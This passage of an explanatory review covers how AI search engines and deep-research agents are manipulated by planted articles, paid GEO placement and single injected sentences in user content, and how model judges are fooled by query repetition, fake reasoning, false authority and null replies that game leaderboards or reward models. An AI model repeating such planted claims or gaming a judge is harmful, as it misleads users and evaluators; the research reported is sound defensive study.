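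In April they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on nine such sites. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a made-up piece of rocket engineering credited to an institute that doesn't exist. Another was an invented ergonomic keyboard. The third was a real debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic. They then asked all ten engines about each topic every day for a week:

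| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Answers citing one | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages cover only the engines that cited an article, starting from the day each engine first cited one. Across all ten engines and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited an article.

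Before the test, neither the engines nor ordinary web searches returned anything about the protocol, so an engine that found the articles had nothing to compare them with. It could still have warned the user that only a few new posts mentioned the protocol. The study can't show how often engines gave such a warning, because it counted the citations and invented details in the answers but didn't record whether the answers endorsed them.

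The engines used the articles differently. Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, repeated an invented detail in 66% of its answers about the protocol after it first cited an article. Perplexity cited an article in 37% of its answers but never repeated an invented detail. It may have given the articles' claims less weight, or its answers may just have been less specific.

### Why the other topics did worse

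Southern's summary of the study, which says that the other topics "mostly didn't land", is accurate for the keyboard and the debate but not for a follow-up that Liu and colleagues ran with ten more invented subjects. These included a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. They published three posts on each subject, and for nine of the ten, at least one engine cited a post. Across all engines and days, 32% of the answers cited a post and 29% repeated an invented detail. The exception was a scented storage box. The engines apparently misread its name and searched for something else, so they never retrieved the posts.

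The debate about programmers probably did badly because people had already written so much about it. This explanation fits the keyboard less well, since nobody had written about that either. But the keyboard questions were about comparing and buying products, and pages about real keyboards can answer those. Liu and colleagues think existing coverage matters but don't claim to have isolated the cause, because the topics also differed in novelty and in the kind of question.

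The follow-up offers some support for the idea that competing pages matter, though ten subjects are too few to be sure. Its three household products (the storage box, a toy and a smart door latch) got citations from an average of 2.3 engines, compared with 6 for the other seven subjects.

The researchers avoided health, finance and politics for ethical reasons. The results may not apply to those subjects, because they usually have plenty of good pages and search companies may treat them more carefully.

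### Choosing where to publish

A manipulator can improve the odds of retrieval by posting on a website that the engines already cite often. Liu and colleagues wrote a pair of matching articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site the engines often cited and the other on a site the engines rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first visible effect in all five pairs. The other sites needed at least 20 posts to have any effect. In the worst case, the researchers put 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and no engine cited any of them within a week.

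The articles in each pair had the same structure and length, so the difference is hard to attribute to how well a model judged the writing. All the articles had short paragraphs, subheadings, a question-and-answer section and signs of authority such as statistics or quotations. The study didn't test plain versions, so it doesn't show whether these features helped.

The sites an engine cites most may reflect its owner's business interests as well as the sites' quality. Wenxin, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24% of its citations from Baidu's sites, about 14 times the share that other engines gave those sites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found a similar pattern at Google over 11,500 queries. Google's AI answers were more likely than its ordinary results to include content that Google owns, and less likely to include popular, government and educational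 sites.

An engine can keep citing a false page after the page is deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages about the protocol four days later, when the test ended. An engine may keep a stored copy, so a correction at the source can take time to reach users.

### A citation for $14

Companies sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms advertising GEO services and paid one of them $14 to promote an invented microscopy technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of payment, the firm had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented terms.

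The firm used established accounts that had posted about unrelated commercial subjects. But this was a single purchase, and PedoSAT was easy to promote because no other page mentioned it, whereas a company selling a real vacuum cleaner would have to compete with other sellers.

Prices elsewhere in the Chinese market suggest that real products take more work to promote. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* reports that agencies typically plant 40 to 50 articles before a client sees results, and charge up to 100,000 yuan ($14,000), a thousand times what the researchers paid. Jiemian News' *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers* reports that most buyers are in online retail, consumer goods and financial services. It says some operators hide cues for machines in their pages or flood the web with low-quality text, while more respectable firms monitor how chatbots describe a brand.

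Publishing more articles seems to bring more citations, though with diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented gadgets on a single site. The gadget with one article got 24 citations, and the one with 20 articles got 128, or about 6 per article. Each gadget had a different number of articles, so some of the difference in citations may come from the gadgets themselves.

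Individuals can exploit AI answers too. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used AI Overviews, Google's generated search summaries, to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. This kind of manipulation is easier when the subject is a private individual, because the model may find few other pages about him.

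### Pages that admitted they were fake

Models can repeat false claims even when the page itself reveals the deception. Researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put papers about it online. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described the clues she had left. The main author was an invented scientist whose name translates as "the Lying Loser", from a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The text stated, "This entire paper is made up." According to NDTV, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity still presented the condition as real.

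There was no honest page about bixonimania to retrieve, but the papers themselves contained enough evidence for a model to reject them. Some of the chatbots may not have read the papers, and may instead have relied on a short extract from a search engine or on their training data. NDTV reports that the answers changed after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. By then, pages explaining the hoax existed, although the companies may also have intervened.

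Researchers in India made the same mistake when they cited the fake papers in a study in the medical journal *Cureus*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, such citations suggest that the scientists hadn't read what they cited.

A parody paper about mitochondria gives a cleaner comparison, because The Decoder tested several engines on the same invented disease, "Kyloren syndrome". Google's AI Overview presented it as a medical fact. ChatGPT's search found the paper and said that the syndrome appeared in a satirical article. Both engines had the paper and neither could have found a serious account of the syndrome, so they probably differed in how their models judged the text or in how much of it the models received. Perplexity didn't cite the paper and instead discussed the psychology of Kylo Ren, the *Star Wars* character. It may have rejected the paper or never retrieved it.

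### Why older kinds of spam rarely get through

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested traditional spam. They collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached the top 50 results on Google for a particular query, with 200 pages for each of five techniques:

- mixing illicit advertising into copied, legitimate text
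- redirecting visitors from a reputable site to the spammer's site
- cloaking, which means showing the search engine a different page from the one visitors see
- keyword stuffing
- link farms, or networks of poor sites that link to one another

They then entered the same queries into nine AI search engines. On average, the engines kept 99.78% of the pages out of their answers. The average rates for each stage imply roughly this path for 1,000 pages:

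| Stage | Pages reaching it | Pages stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 1,000 | 157 |
| Retrieving pages | 843 | 828 |
| Choosing what to cite | 15 | 13 |

About two pages in 1,000 ended up in an answer. This is good for users, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can recognise spam, because the models saw only about 15 of the pages.

Some of the protection was accidental, because ChatGPT didn't search the web for 76% of the queries. In about a third of those cases it refused on safety grounds, since many of the queries concerned illegal goods or services. In the rest, it mistook the query for a statement that needed no search.

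Part of the retrieval stage's success also comes from how the researchers chose the pages. Each page had ranked well on Google for one exact query, but AI search engines usually reword a query before searching. When Chen and colleagues entered the reworded queries into Google itself, 98% of them no longer returned the spam page. Honest pages chosen the same way might often be missing too, but the main results include no comparable figure for them. A spammer who guesses the reworded queries could also get more spam pages retrieved.

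Most of the pages that reached an answer did so on Perplexity and Komo, a small AI search engine. Based on the stage rates, about 16 in 1,000 pages reached an answer on Komo, 6 on Perplexity, and no more than 2 on any other engine. More than half of the successful pages on Komo and Perplexity mixed advertising into copied text, so they contained some genuine content that a model could find relevant. No keyword-stuffed page reached an answer. The study tested early versions of these services, with models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

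In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 test websites promoting invented brands, with 50 sites for each of nine versions of the text. They told the engines to search only these sites. If the versions had made no difference, each would have supplied about 11% of the pages retrieved. On Perplexity, sites with shorter paragraphs supplied 28%, sites stuffed with likely rewordings of queries supplied 20%, and unedited sites supplied 7%.

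These are shares of the successes, not success rates, and the sites competed only with one another. Shorter paragraphs may help a page that is already among the engine's candidates, but the test doesn't show that they would help an unknown site become one. Liu and colleagues' 40 ignored WordPress posts suggest that becoming a candidate can be the harder part. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the test sites.

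### A comment on somebody else's page

A manipulator can add text to a page that engines already use instead of trying to get a new page retrieved. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. Their searches vary between runs but often lead to the same forum threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

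The researchers tested three open systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. They intercepted the live search results and added a sentence of about 13 words to the extract from one popular page, without posting anything online. The added sentence recommended something that doesn't exist.

The abstract says that such text can be "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports", but this describes only the reports for which the search had returned the altered page. It is also the share that mentioned the invented product or company by name, not the share that cited the page. Over all the reports, the figure is 22% to 37%:

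| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the product, if returned | Report named the product, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

Even the lower figures assume that the search engine shows the new sentence in its short extract, which a real attacker can't guarantee. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, with a longer recommendation at the end of up to three of them, 18% to 31% of reports named the product. Moderators might also have deleted a comment actually posted to Reddit before any search engine indexed it.

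In this test, the model made errors even when better pages were available. One report on Mexican food in Austin named several real restaurants and then added "Sol Azteca", which the researchers had made up. The model accepted a single sentence from a stranger without checking that the restaurant existed. People also take restaurant tips from strangers online, but most would discover the mistake when they looked for the address.

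The manipulation seemed to work less well for some subjects. When the search returned the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports recommended an invented roadside assistance company, depending on the system, but only 0% to 30% recommended an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models were more sceptical about an unknown currency, but each figure rests on only a few questions.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum, and they changed how they moderated it. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The altered text reached the agent in 22% of cases, and 10% of all reports named a compound that doesn't exist. No one has measured how often the attempts the moderators described succeeded.

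The leading commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite such pages. On the original 176 questions, 12% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to sites where users write the content, compared with 0.4% from OpenAI's Deep Research. An agent that rarely cites these pages may still read some of them.

### What Google forbids

Until May 2026, Google's spam policy defined spam as web content meant to deceive users or to manipulate the search system "in order to rank highly". The new definition covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, and the policy page now gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Prominence is broader than rank, since a company may want an AI answer to recommend its brand without caring which page the answer cites. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews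 and AI Mode* explains that using spam tactics to get a brand featured can also break the rules.

Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. These penalties are suited to spammers who have their own websites. Someone who adds a false recommendation to a Reddit thread has no site for Google to demote, and demoting the thread would also hide the honest comments. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell Tech research as evidence that the policy is hard to enforce at the source.

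Google has since put more responsibility on sites that host other people's content. In *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*, Schwartz (2026) reports that Google's advice to these sites now explicitly covers tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps. In *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, Montti (2026) interprets the October change as a sign of where Google's human reviewers will look next.

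Google also updated its spam systems in June and August. The June update was the first since the policy changed (Southern, 2026, *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*). The August update reportedly focused on mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). There seem to be no published figures on how many sites Google has penalised for manipulating AI answers.

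The closest thing to a measurement of manipulation on the live web is about companies that publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that AI Overviews now cite such lists 38% less often. Enforcement may explain the drop, but so could a change in how Google selects pages for its summaries.

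Rijo also reports that 83% of the AI answers that used one of these lists as a source left out the company that had published it. The models may have discounted the company's self-praise or rated the company a poor match for the question.

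## What happens to evaluations and rankings built on these judgments?

A model judge can rank two search systems correctly despite many wrong labels, as long as its errors affect both systems equally. Suppose they don't. For each query, system A returns six relevant texts and four ordinary irrelevant ones. System B returns five relevant texts and five that only repeat the query. The judge accepts 95% of relevant texts, 5% of ordinary irrelevant texts and 50% of texts that repeat the query. On average, it credits the systems with this many relevant texts:

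- System A: 6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 = 5.9
- System B: 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.50 = 7.25

System A is better, but system B wins easily. A check on ordinary texts would not have revealed the problem, because the judge is correct on 95% of them.

Testing more queries only makes the wrong result look more certain. On one query, chance errors typically move the gap between the two scores by about 1.4, so A sometimes comes out ahead. Averaging over 100 queries reduces this to about 0.14, so B, with its lead of 1.35, is almost guaranteed to come out ahead.

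B overtakes A once the judge accepts more than 23% of the texts that repeat the query. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 was close to that threshold, giving the top grade to 26% of nonsense passages containing the query. GPT-4o accepted almost none, so it would probably have ranked the two systems correctly.

The example counts only the relevant texts among the first ten results, which is one of the measures on which model and human labels may rank systems differently. In *NormasTCU*, asking the model for a rationale made its rankings of systems more accurate, even though its individual labels remained just as inflated.

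### When the judge is also the ranker

System B's owner may not be trying to cheat. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a 3 to the passage that mentions salmonella but no cooking temperature. If a search engine uses the same model as its reranker, the engine puts that passage at the top and the judge then gives the engine full credit, a problem researchers call circularity.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), by Faggioli, Dietz, Clarke and colleagues, warned of this early on. It also suggested that the problem might not arise, because a good judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine or might have information that the engine lacks. The paper conceded that the first reason fails if the model only has to reorder a few candidates, as a reranker does.

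The dispute intensified after the organisers of TREC's 2024 evaluation concluded that GPT-4o's labels could replace human ones for comparing systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) rejected that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that very weak systems are easy to rank, which raises the overall agreement between two rankings. Kendall's τ was 0.89 across all the systems but only 0.51 among the best 20, where the model's labels and the assessors' labels disagreed on which system was better in 24% of pairs. Any two judges would agree less about nearly equal systems, and with only 27 queries some of the disagreement must be noise. But researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, so they most need the ranking to be accurate at the top.

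Clarke's team had also submitted an entry designed to exploit the judge. The team pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had GPT-4o compare the best ones in pairs. The entry came 5th under the official GPT-4o labels and 28th under the assessors' labels. Keeping the official prompt secret would not have prevented this, because the team had used a different one.

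A second entry from the same team used a model judge to reorder the organisers' baseline results. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd place under the model's labels and from 9th to 4th under the assessors'. A judge can therefore make a good reranker, and a high score from a model isn't proof of gaming. But the model ranked this entry 3rd and the team's other entry 5th, while the assessors ranked them 4th and 28th, so the model's labels alone gave little sign of which one was good.

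Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this. They reordered every system's results using the official GPT-4o labels and compared the model's ranking of the systems with the assessors' ranking again:

| Systems compared | τ, original results | τ, all reordered by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

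The reordering consistently improved the systems according to the assessors, but the scores based on the model's labels rose far too much. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the model's labels, on a measure where 1 means a perfect order, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with the assessors' labels.

The inflated scores are the clearest evidence of circularity. The drop in τ is harder to interpret, because reordering every system with the same labels makes the systems more alike, so even a fair judge would find them harder to rank. Among the best 20 systems, most of the disagreement existed before the reordering.

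The organisers don't seem to have published a direct reply. In 2025, TREC made judging a separate task and received 36 entries from five groups. Upadhyay and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 study, concluded that automated judging "remains a challenging task", although the 2025 grading scheme was also harder than the earlier one.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes a more general argument. Soboroff works at NIST, which runs TREC, and co-authored the 2024 study that Clarke and Dietz criticised. Soboroff argues that retrieving and judging are the same problem, since both involve predicting which documents are relevant. An evaluation uses one set of predictions as the answer key and measures the other set against it, so no system can score higher than the key.

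Suppose ten passages in a collection answer a query. A model builds the answer key from eight of them and two passages that don't answer it. A search engine that returns the model's ten choices scores 10 out of 10, while a better engine that returns all ten correct passages scores 8. An older model's labels may therefore make a better new model look worse.

Soboroff had seen an extreme version of this in 2001, after replacing TREC's human labels with documents picked at random from those the competing systems had found. The best systems then scored as badly as the worst. Other researchers later explained that a document found by many systems counted in favour of all of them, so systems scored higher under the random labels if they resembled one another. The best systems scored poorly because they had found documents that the others missed.

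Soboroff accepts that a human answer key also limits the performance an evaluation can measure, but search engines exist to serve people, so human judgment is a sensible ideal. This argument is strongest for TREC, where the person who invented the search topic also judges the results, and weaker when a company would otherwise hire strangers to guess what a searcher wanted. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-4 predicted searchers' ratings better than any group of human labellers did, so an answer key made by the model may have allowed higher performance to be measured.

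The ceiling also matters less for systems well below it. In the example above, an engine that finds nine real answers will usually outscore one that finds six, unless the weaker engine shares the model's mistakes. The ceiling matters most for the strongest systems, which are also the most likely to contain the same kind of model as the judge.

Soboroff allows some exceptions. A model can write the answer key if it has information that the competing systems lack, such as human labels for the same queries. Model labels may also be good enough as rough training data, and a model could check the assessors' work for mistakes.

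### Do judges favour systems like themselves?

Balog and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini models. They used the human labels to put each query's candidate passages in a perfect order, and then damaged that order in controlled ways. Human assessors and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored these orderings alongside those of real rerankers. These are some of the scores on TREC's 2019 queries, where 1 is the maximum:

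| Ordering | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect by human labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Same, with first and last passages swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Reranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| RankT5, another model-based reranker | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Gemini scored both model-based rerankers above the "perfect" ordering. Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias, but the comparison is also partly circular in favor of the human labels, because the "perfect" ordering was built from those labels and then evaluated with them. The result shows that Gemini and the rerankers share preferences that the assessors don't, but it doesn't show whose preferences would serve searchers better.

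Another comparison avoids this problem because both systems were real rerankers. On the 2020 queries, a reranker using the older model FLAN-UL2 scored 0.72 under human labels and one using Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the Gemini reranker scored higher, 0.93 to 0.92, and that difference was significant. A researcher who relied on the judge would have reported an improvement that the human labels did not support.

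*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight rerankers as judges by having them label each passage relevant or not. In about 40% of comparisons, the rerankers agreed with TREC's assessors at least as well as the GPT-4o judge did. This supports Soboroff's claim that ranking and judging are the same problem.

Each of these judges rated its own reranker highest, which is almost inevitable because a system that sorts passages by its own scores will look good when the same scores decide which passages are relevant. The more informative result is that each judge rated other rerankers from its own family next highest. Choosing a judge other than the exact model used in the system under test is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

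The newest judges in these studies date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests with the leading models of 2026.

### Rules for using a model judge

Few people who use model judges now argue for removing humans entirely. Balog and colleagues say the goal should be to make better use of assessors' limited time by having models choose which systems people should test. They recommend using the same judge and prompt for every system in a comparison, publishing both, and checking a representative sample of the labels against human labels.

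*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer set of rules, written by people from both sides of the dispute. They include Clarke and Microsoft's Craswell, who co-wrote both the Bing study and the TREC study that Clarke had criticised. The paper's main rule on circularity is to avoid any judge that the system under test may contain, and any close relative of such a judge. It also recommends regularly collecting human labels on new topics, because a judge that ranked the systems of 2024 correctly may fail on later systems.

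Adding a human reviewer doesn't always help. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to go along with it, even when it was clearly wrong. This may be one reason TREC's 2024 rankings came no closer to the fully human ones when assessors corrected the model's labels. The paper suggests giving reviewers some deliberately wrong labels to see whether they notice.

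The two sets of rules conflict over the judge's prompt. Balog and colleagues want researchers to publish its exact wording, whereas Dietz and colleagues want contests to hide it so that entrants can't tune their systems to it. An organiser could publish the prompt after entries close, but would then need a new one for the next contest.

According to Dietz and colleagues, the design software company Canva tests changes to its search without relevance labels. It has a model invent a document, some similar documents and a query from someone trying to find the first document again, so the right answer is known from the start. Canva uses these tests to reject bad changes early, then tries the promising ones on real users. The method suits searches for a particular file better than open questions, which may have many good answers.

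### Leaderboards and empty answers

Model judges also rank chatbots on public leaderboards such as AlpacaEval. A high rank is good publicity, and anyone can study the judge's prompt.

In 2024, researchers showed that a program could outscore leading chatbots on leaderboards judged by language models by giving the same meaningless reply to every question. The reply imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, which made the judge misread where the instructions ended and the answers began. Correcting scores for length did not prevent this, because the reply hadn't won by being long.

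Researchers in 2025 found a simpler failure in judges that check answers against a reference. Some accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer, or an opening such as "Let's solve this step by step" with nothing after it. The failure affects training as well as leaderboards, because developers use such judges to reward models, and a model can learn to produce only the opening. The researchers fixed most of the problem by retraining a judge on empty openings marked as wrong. The retrained judge resists the tricks in its training data, but someone may still find others that work.

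### Choosing what the next model reads

Judgments of quality also affect what a language model learns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That is far more text than people could grade, so developers often have a large model grade a sample and then train a small classifier to grade the rest the same way.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe how they graded web pages for a family of French and English models. Llama 3.1 70B first graded 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, based on their accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a small classifier on these grades and ran it on billions of pages. The classifier read at most 512 tokens of each page (roughly 400 words), so a long article's grade depended on its opening.

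In a test on 10,000 documents, the classifier gave the same grade as Llama 81% of the time. When the classifier graded a document high, Llama had done the same 73% of the time. These figures don't show how often a knowledgeable person would agree with the classifier, which may have copied Llama's mistakes.

The filter seemed to help. The researchers trained four small models on equal amounts of English text, and the two that did best on standard benchmarks were the one trained on the top 10% of pages and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset selected for educational value.

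Results for the full-sized models were more mixed. A model judge preferred their writing to that of similar models, but they scored lower on benchmarks. This preference is weaker evidence than it seems because another model had selected the training text, and both may rate the same kind of prose highly.

Godey and colleagues also examined why some other filters lead to higher benchmark scores. When benchmark questions leak onto the web, these filters tend to rate their quality very highly. A clear question with a correct answer is good text by most standards, so the high rating isn't exactly a mistake. But if a filter keeps 10% of all pages and 90% of the pages with leaked questions, those pages become nine times as common in the training data as they were on the web. A model trained on that data does better on the benchmark, and its developers may conclude that the filter found better text.

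To see how much leaked test questions could raise scores, the researchers continued training one version of their models on benchmark questions. Its scores became competitive, and its writing got only moderately worse. But even when test questions made up 75% of the text in this last stage, the model only moderately outperformed other open models. Leaks may therefore explain part of a filter's apparent success, but probably not all of it.

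Search engines can pass on a judge's errors in the same way. Balog and colleagues note that Microsoft retrains parts of Bing on labels from language models. If those labels favoured texts that repeat the query, the next ranker would learn to return more of them.

### Writers who adapt to a ranker

People who publish pages also respond to rankings. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this over 20 rounds, starting with pages about products, books, web questions, news and debates. In each round:

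1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of citations and similarity to the query. It picked the five features that best identified the winners.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing pages to match the winners on those five features, with instructions to preserve the facts.

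Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each page's accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The correlation between these ratings and a page's resemblance to the current winners fell in all six subject areas, for example, from 0.20 to 0.10 for web questions and from 0.16 to 0.06 for news.

The explanation is probably the same as for headings, which stop indicating quality once the writers of poor pages add them too. Rewriting gave more pages the winners' features without making them equally good. When Gao and colleagues checked this by repeating the simulation with randomly chosen targets, the correlation hardly changed for retail products and rose slightly for debates. For news it fell by 0.04, compared with 0.10 in the main simulation, so rewriting alone may account for some of the larger drop.

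The effect is small, though. Even at the start, the correlation was only 0.20, so resemblance to the winners accounted for just 4% of the variation in quality. The pages didn't generally get worse either. Their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose for retail products.

For web questions, an answer written from the pages after 20 rounds of rewriting covered a smaller share of a checklist than one written from the original pages, by about 15 percentage points. Coverage changed little for the other two kinds of informational query, falling 3 points for news and rising 3 for debates. Pages that are acceptable individually can make a worse collection if rewriting removes different details from each, but the study doesn't establish that this happened.

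The simulated writers had an unusually clear view of what the ranker rewarded, whereas real writers have to guess from a few results. The ranker also stayed the same throughout. A real search company could retrain its ranker when the old signs of quality became unreliable, but it would need fresh evidence of which pages were good. Using the same model to label pages would probably reward the same features again.

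## What makes a model judge harder to fool?

The simplest remedy to try is a better judge, and the best models of 2026 pick right answers over wrong ones far more reliably than GPT-4o did. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary texts may still be fooled by altered ones. A fair test applies the same manipulation to two judges that are as similar as possible apart from the factor being tested.

### Reasoning before the verdict

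*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can either give a verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. When another model had padded the worse answer in each pair, the judge's consistency was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it. On unaltered pairs, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and took 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times the computation. Reasoning still needs a capable model. Even with it, the smallest version of Qwen 3, with 0.6 billion parameters, got fewer than half of the hardest chat comparisons right.

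Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested larger models on multiple-choice questions. They added a statement that lent false authority to a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, does not:

| Subject | V3, unaltered | V3, false authority | R1, unaltered | R1, false authority |
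|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% | 33% | 94% | 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% | 20% | 91% | 78% |
| History | 67% | 49% | 69% | 52% |
| Psychology | 78% | 66% | 82% | 70% |

R1 resisted manipulation much better than V3 in maths and chemistry, where a model can often work out the answer. In history and psychology, which depend more on remembered facts, it lost about as much accuracy as V3. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found a similar pattern without any manipulation. Reasoning helped judges when they had to check steps, as in maths and coding, but added little on factual recall. It sometimes did harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

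Reasoning helped less when judges had to pick the answer people prefer. On one set of answer pairs, Wang and colleagues falsely told the judges that most people favoured the worse answer. V3's accuracy fell from 70% to 25% and R1's from 73% to 37%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, fell only from 76% to 65%.

Reasoning models also have a particular weakness for text that looks like reasoning. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, the models became more likely to prefer the second. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that ordinary models were about 10% more robust than reasoning models to superficial signs of reasoning. This matters for product pages because some of the most effective promotional text that Jin and colleagues tested looked like a reasoned comparison.

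Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge stricter, either. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026), human assessors gave passages an average relevance label of 0.79. GPT-5.1 gave them 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it. The paper argues that most of the passages GPT-5.1 upgraded were relevant in ways the assessors had missed. That may be right, but a judge that looks harder for a connection to the query may also find one in a page written to suggest it. The study didn't test altered passages.

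### Larger and newer models

Larger models resist some tricks better, but the gains level off. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) exposed models to repeated fallacious arguments. Llama 3.1 resisted "slippery slope" arguments 75% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 87% with 70 billion, and 88% with 405 billion. The largest version resisted equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, only 29% of the time.

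A judge can miss fewer manipulations simply by giving lower grades to everything. When Tamber and Lin put a stray sentence at the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o looked worse than the weaker Llama 3.1 8B because it gave 53% of them a 3, while Llama gave only 23% a 3. But Llama also gave 40% a grade below 2, which is too harsh if the answer is still there.

Paying for a leading model may not help with checking sources either. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and gpt-oss-120b lowest, but all eight margins of error overlapped. On the easier question of whether the source was relevant, GPT-5-mini clearly beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

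*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) tested several current small judges against nine manipulations and found that emotional rewriting and invented citations changed verdicts most. They usually backfired. When an invented citation changed a verdict, the judge turned against the answer containing it in 89% of cases. Gemma 4 26B was among the most robust judges, but a Gemma model of the same size did no better than chance against invented citations in Yin and colleagues' test. That test surrounded the citations with institutional references and jargon, which may have made them more persuasive. A single test is therefore weak evidence that a model resists false authority in general.

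In the same paper, diffusion models, which refine a whole text at once instead of writing it word by word, scored highest. Most of their lead came from the poor results of one comparison model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

### More criteria and more instructions

Changing the prompt is an option for a team that can't change its model. In Alaofi and colleagues' tests, longer prompts made GPT-4 harder to fool with nonsense. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) splits the judgment into four questions, which ask how precisely the passage answers the query, whether it is about the whole subject of the query, how much of it is on that subject, and whether it gives useful background. The model grades the passage from 0 to 3 on each question, using a separate prompt each time.

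In one version, a program adds the four grades and converts the total to a label. A total of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0. If a nonsense text contains the query and fools the judge completely on subject but on nothing else, its total is 3 and its label is still 0. The rule is much weaker against a text that is on the right subject but has no substance. The salmonella passage might get 0 for precision, 3 for subject, 3 for coverage and 2 for background. Its total of 8 would give it a 2, although it contains no answer and deserves a 1.

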